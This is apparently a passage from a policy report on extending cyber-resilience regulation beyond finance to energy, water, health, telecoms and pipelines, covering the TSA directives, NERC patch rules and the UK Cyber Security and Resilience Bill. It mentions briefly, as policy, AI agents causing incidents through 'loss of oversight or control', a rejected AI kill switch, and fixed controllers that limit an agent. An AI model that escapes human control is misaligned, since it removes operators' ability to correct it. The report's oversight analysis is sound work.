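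The most reliable way to test whether supervision changes what banks do would be a randomized comparison. The ECB can't inspect every bank at once, so it could randomly order its inspections of banks with similar risks, then compare patching times at the banks it has inspected with those at banks still waiting. This would be easier to defend than withholding a warning from half the banks.

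## Whether the approach works in energy, health and other critical sectors

Banks depend on companies that no financial supervisor inspects. A bank that has installed every patch and rehearsed its recovery may still be unable to make payments if its telephone network or electricity supply fails. Attackers can use frontier AI against those suppliers too.

Power stations, hospitals and banks run much of the same software, so security agencies give them much the same advice. But there is good reason to doubt that the rest of the financial authorities' approach would work outside finance. Unlike a large bank, a small water company may have no supervisors who follow it all year, no rule about how long its services may be down, and no profits to spend on engineers, so a letter asking it to act may change little.

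Electricity is ahead of finance in setting recovery targets, though. The government requires Britain's electricity system operator to be able, by 31 December 2026, to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours of a complete blackout, and all demand within five days. Each bank, by contrast, chooses its own impact tolerances. But a bank that can tolerate only four hours without payments would need its own generators and perhaps five days of diesel, and its diesel supplier would need working phones.

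### Who leads and who can give orders

In the United States, every other critical sector also has a lead agency that works with CISA, but that agency is not necessarily the sector's regulator. For example, the Department of Energy leads on energy, while the binding security standards for the high-voltage grid come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that drafts them with the industry and submits them to a federal commission for approval. States regulate most local power lines. An energy secretary could summon the heads of power companies, as Bessent summoned the bankers, but would have no examiners to send to the companies afterwards.

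British law gives each sector a cyber regulator, mostly under the Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018. The NCSC advises them all.

| Sector | US lead agency | Main cyber regulator in England |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and gas | Department of Energy | The energy department and Ofgem |
| Health | Department of Health and Human Services | The health department |
| Drinking water | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | The environment department, through the Drinking Water Inspectorate |
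| Telecommunications | CISA itself | Ofcom, mainly under a separate act of 2021 |
| Transport | Homeland Security and the Department of Transportation | The transport department, with the Civil Aviation Authority for aviation |

The EU's equivalent is NIS2, a 2022 directive on cyber security in 18 sectors, though DORA takes precedence for financial firms. An organisation must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller report within 72 hours and usually a final one within a month. For the most important organisations, maximum fines must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

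Each country had to write these duties into its own law by October 2024 and choose its own regulators. In May 2025 the European Commission was still pressing 19 of the 27 member states to finish. No European body supervises large power companies directly, as the ECB supervises large banks, so nobody is as well placed to ask for a hundred plans in a common format and compare them.

### Advice since April

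On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) published a call to action for business and government leaders in every sector. The heads of six agencies signed it, one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, and two from the United States (the National Security Agency and CISA). They want leaders to connect fewer systems to the outside world, patch faster, deal with unsupported technology, control who has access, and rehearse for a break-in. They also urge organisations to use AI to defend themselves, and software vendors to make products secure from the start.

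The agencies admit that the five actions are not new, and the actions create no duties. The advice on patching is hardest to follow outside finance. The agencies warn that delay is especially risky for "operational systems with long update cycles", the computers that control physical equipment. A bank can usually restart a web server at night, but a power station may have to wait for planned maintenance to restart a turbine controller. For such machines, the advice to isolate whatever does not need an outside connection is probably more useful than the advice to patch quickly.

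The American standards institute NIST is working on the other danger, from AI that operators use themselves. It announced a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) says the profile would help operators manage the risks of AI and tell their suppliers what they need from AI products. Its examples of such AI include agents that respond to cyber attacks, systems that monitor a plant, and autonomous vehicles.

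Infrastructure often needs deterministic behaviour, meaning the same input always produces the same action. It also needs equipment that fails safely. AI agents built on language models don't naturally offer either. An engineer might, for example, let an agent suggest the speed of a water pump but have a simple fixed controller block any speed that would burst a pipe.

So far NIST has only a plan for its infrastructure profile. Sheh and Stanley are still asking operators how they use AI and which existing guidance confuses them. Banks have had a finished adaptation of the same NIST framework since February. NIST may also have to adjust the infrastructure profile as the framework changes, because it says on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page that it is revising the framework.

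British bodies have mostly issued guidance. In May the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection and some digital services, published guidance on AI-enabled attacks, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). On 1 October the NCSC published advice on highly disruptive attacks, which HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) summarises. The advice covers how to restore "minimum viable operations" before rebuilding everything else. This resembles the stand-in facility that the Bank of England has discussed for critical financial services, but hospitals have no equivalent of the PRA to ask them for test results.

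Telecoms and financial regulators have also acted together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, whose members include Ofcom and the FCA. The forum wrote to ministers about personal AI agents. It expects telecoms and financial companies to approach regulators early about such products, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The letter sets out expectations under existing law and, like the other documents, does not order a power company or a hospital to do anything by a particular date.

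### Old rules in water and electricity

The financial authorities argue that existing duties cover the new threat. The EPA made a similar argument about water in 2023 but later withdrew it.

The United States has about 150,000 public water systems, and inspectors, mostly from the states, visit them every few years. In March 2023 the EPA told the states in a memorandum that these visits must also cover the cyber security of the computers that run the equipment, because existing rules already required inspectors to check equipment and operations. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, joined by two associations of water utilities, arguing that the EPA had made a new rule without consultation. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October before the court had decided the case.

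Critics make much the same complaint about the British joint statement. But a bank has to work with its supervisors for years and can afford to comply, so it has little reason to sue over a disputed reading of a rule. Small water utilities had less to lose by suing, and new security would have been harder for them to pay for. The financial authorities' approach may therefore depend as much on banks' relationship with their supervisors as on the wording of the rules.

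The EPA can still enforce a 2018 act that requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and keep an emergency plan. In May 2024 the agency reported that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since the previous September did not fully comply, and that some still used default passwords. A new letter about frontier AI would not help much, because many utilities have yet to do what the law already requires.

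American electricity companies follow a patching rule that is binding and exact but slow. NERC's standard CIP-007 gives operators of the more important grid systems 35 days to evaluate a new security patch. They then have another 35 days to install it or write a dated plan for reducing the risk. A company could meet both deadlines and still leave a flaw open for 70 days. NERC could shorten the periods, but it would have to draft the change with the industry and get approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

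Budgets also work differently outside finance. A bank's board can decide at any time to spend more on security. In England and Wales, the economic regulator Ofwat decided in December 2024 what water companies could charge customers from 2025 to 2030, well before Mythos was publicly known. If the Drinking Water Inspectorate now wants much faster patching, a company may need Ofwat's agreement to charge customers for it. In energy, Ofgem regulates both prices and cyber security, and its price controls let network companies ask for more cyber security funding partway through the period. That arrangement seems better when the threat changes within months.

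Shutting systems down is a harder decision for hospitals than for banks, because a bank's customers can usually wait a few hours and patients sometimes can't. After the June 2024 cyberattack on Synnovis, which analyses blood for hospitals in London, the NHS postponed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, according to a UK government policy statement. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood test result during the attack had contributed to a patient's death.

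### What happened when the TSA gave orders

American pipelines offer a precedent for binding orders. On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half the fuel used on the American east coast, found ransomware on its office computers. The attackers had got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. The company had no evidence that they had reached the equipment that moves the fuel, but it shut the pipeline down as a precaution. By the time it began restarting the pipeline five days later, petrol stations across the southeast had run out of fuel.

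The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, also oversees pipeline security. It had relied on voluntary guidelines. Between 2010 and 2018, its pipeline branch had between one and 14 staff, according to Congress's auditors.

Twenty days after the attack, the TSA issued a binding directive to the operators of about 100 critical pipelines. It could skip consultation because Congress had given it emergency powers. Operators had to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours and name a coordinator whom officials could reach at any time. They also had 30 days to compare their defences with the voluntary guidelines and report the gaps. These duties were simple and mostly lasted, though a year later the TSA extended the deadline for reporting incidents from 12 hours to 24.

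In July 2021 the TSA went much further and prescribed particular defences, such as multi-factor authentication and deadlines for installing patches and changing passwords. Many of these suited office computers better than the equipment that runs a pipeline. An old pressure controller may not support multi-factor authentication, and installing a patch on it may mean stopping the flow. An operator facing a fixed deadline could therefore have to break the directive or interrupt the fuel supply that the directive was supposed to protect. Operators requested permission to use alternatives, but the TSA had few specialists to judge the requests.

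The TSA rewrote the directive in July 2022 around four results. Operators had to:

- separate their networks, so that the pipeline could run safely if attackers took over the office computers
- control who had access to critical systems
- monitor those systems continuously
- patch them according to risk

Each operator wrote a plan for achieving these results, with a schedule, and sent it to the TSA. Once the TSA approved the plan, the operator had to carry it out.

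Shah's Notice & Comment article uses the directives to show the drawbacks of emergency measures that lack procedural detail. He may be right about the procedure, but the technical measures of July 2021 failed because they were too detailed. The final arrangement resembles the ECB's action plans, but an approved pipeline plan is binding, unlike a bank's.

The episode weakens the argument that rules always come too late, since the TSA imposed binding requirements on the industry within three weeks. It also supports the financial authorities' preference for specifying outcomes, because the TSA took a year to learn that it could not prescribe the same defences for every pipeline. It provides little evidence on whether pipelines became harder to break into. The directives need regular renewal, and in November 2024 the TSA proposed a permanent rule that would also cover railways.

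### The British bill

Britain is trying to strengthen its rules for all these sectors through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would reform and add to the 2018 regulations (UK government, *Summary of the Bill*). The government introduced it on 12 November 2025. The Commons debated its remaining stages on 16 June 2026 (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*), and by September it had reached report stage in the Lords (Mondaq, *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*). MPs debated it again in late November. At the start of December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described it as upcoming.

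Companies would have more time after that. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that many of the main reforms need secondary legislation, and according to the website compliancehub.wiki, they will probably not have real effect until around 2028. If the Five Eyes agencies are right that the threat changes within months, regulators will have to rely on the 2018 regulations and on advice through several generations of models.

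The bill would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would also cover more companies. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* lists them, including data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, many companies that manage other organisations' IT, and companies that can remotely control at least 300 megawatts of household appliances. An attacker who switched on 300 megawatts of car chargers at once could disturb the grid much as the loss of a small power station would. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers, as the Treasury does for finance, and might consider companies like Synnovis.

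The UK government added a provision on AI after the July attack on Hugging Face. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it learn how AI incidents happen. The provision lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident, according to Miller's *Cyber security*. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what this would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

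Jack Miller objects that an organisation would report a near miss only voluntarily, if at all. His company, HelmGuard, works in AI security and could gain from stricter rules, but the objection is a good one. Airlines and air traffic controllers have long had to report near misses, because regulators learn from them before anyone dies. According to HSF Kramer, the government said in October that it would look at how to identify and report near misses with AI.

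Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience instead of a regulator for each sector. According to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*, he wanted this because he thinks the bill covers too few sectors and because many people find the present system fragmented. A single regulator would notice sooner that the same flaw had appeared in a hospital and a reservoir, but it might know less than a water inspector about the effects of switching off a pump. The government has rejected the idea so far.

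It also rejected an amendment by Lord Clement-Jones for a "kill switch". Ministers argued that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people building or misusing it elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*. Yet in September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*).

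A planned ban on ransom payments would make recovery more important. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* announced on 3 December that public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure would no longer be allowed to pay, and the government intends to legislate for this in a different bill. If criminals expect no money, they have less reason to attack a hospital, but the ban won't deter a hostile state that only wants disruption. A hospital without good backups would also lose the last resort of paying, although paying is not very reliable. Colonial paid about $4.4 million for a decryption tool so slow that the company used its own backups as well.

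### A telephone failure that stopped payments

Canada has already had a telecoms failure that spread to payments, and it involved no attacker. Early on 8 July 2022, engineers at Rogers, one of the country's largest telephone and internet companies, removed a filter from its network while installing an update. Traffic overwhelmed the central routers, and about 12 million customers lost service. Interac, which runs Canada's debit card network, also lost service, so shops across the country could not take debit cards and people could not send money through its e-Transfer service. Some callers could not reach emergency services.

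Rogers had to act first because only its engineers could repair the network. The engineers struggled even to talk to one another because they relied on Rogers phones. The Bank of Canada oversaw e-Transfer as an important payment system but had no authority over Rogers. Banks could do little more than suggest that customers use cash or credit cards. Three days later, the industry minister, who was responsible for telecoms, met the heads of the telephone companies and gave them 60 days to agree on how they would help one another in the next emergency. The companies signed an agreement that September, and Interac added a second network supplier.

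Interac could have bought from a second supplier earlier, and a financial supervisor could reasonably have asked why it hadn't. Supervisors can reduce the effects of a telecoms failure this way without any power over the telephone company. A second supplier helps less if an attacker uses the same flaw against both, which is more likely if both run the same equipment.

If that happened in Britain, each authority would know its first task. The telephone companies would tell Ofcom and try to isolate the damage. The NCSC would help them work out how the attacker got in and warn other networks. Banks would report failing payments to the PRA and the FCA, and the Bank of England could keep its settlement system open late so that delayed payments still went through that day.

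It's less clear who would settle conflicts between sectors. A telephone company may need to disconnect part of its network to stop an attacker, which would cut off banks and hospitals that still have service. The NCSC can advise the company but can't make the decision for it, and Ofcom may not know which banks would stop operating. When repairs begin, engineers have to choose whether to reconnect emergency calls, power station control rooms or payment systems first. The PRA can't require them to reconnect banks sooner. Ministers could decide in the government's emergency committee, but they would need a list of which critical services run over which cables, and each regulator knows only its own sector's part of that list.

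Each sector's recovery can also depend on the others. Telephone masts need electricity, the crews who repair power lines need telephones, and both need fuel, which has to be paid for. Every regulator could approve the recovery plans in its own sector without noticing that each plan assumes the other sectors will recover first. A joint exercise would be a cheap way to discover this problem, provided that power and telephone companies took part as well as banks.

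A cyber attack can also leave people without money even when every bank is working. On 28 November, the Department for Work and Pensions announced that it had suffered a cyber attack. For a time it could not pay pensions and benefits, according to a BBC report cited in Deutschlandfunk's *In Großbritannien sollen Lösegeldzahlungen öffentlicher Einrichtungen an Hacker verboten werden* (2026). ITPro calls the attack "AI-fuelled", but 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* notes that investigations were still under way.

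The department probably provides more household income than any British employer, yet neither the PRA nor the FCA supervises it, and it has no impact tolerance under their rules. Banks could have offered temporary overdrafts to customers whose pensions were late, but they would have needed the department to tell them who those customers were and when the money would come.
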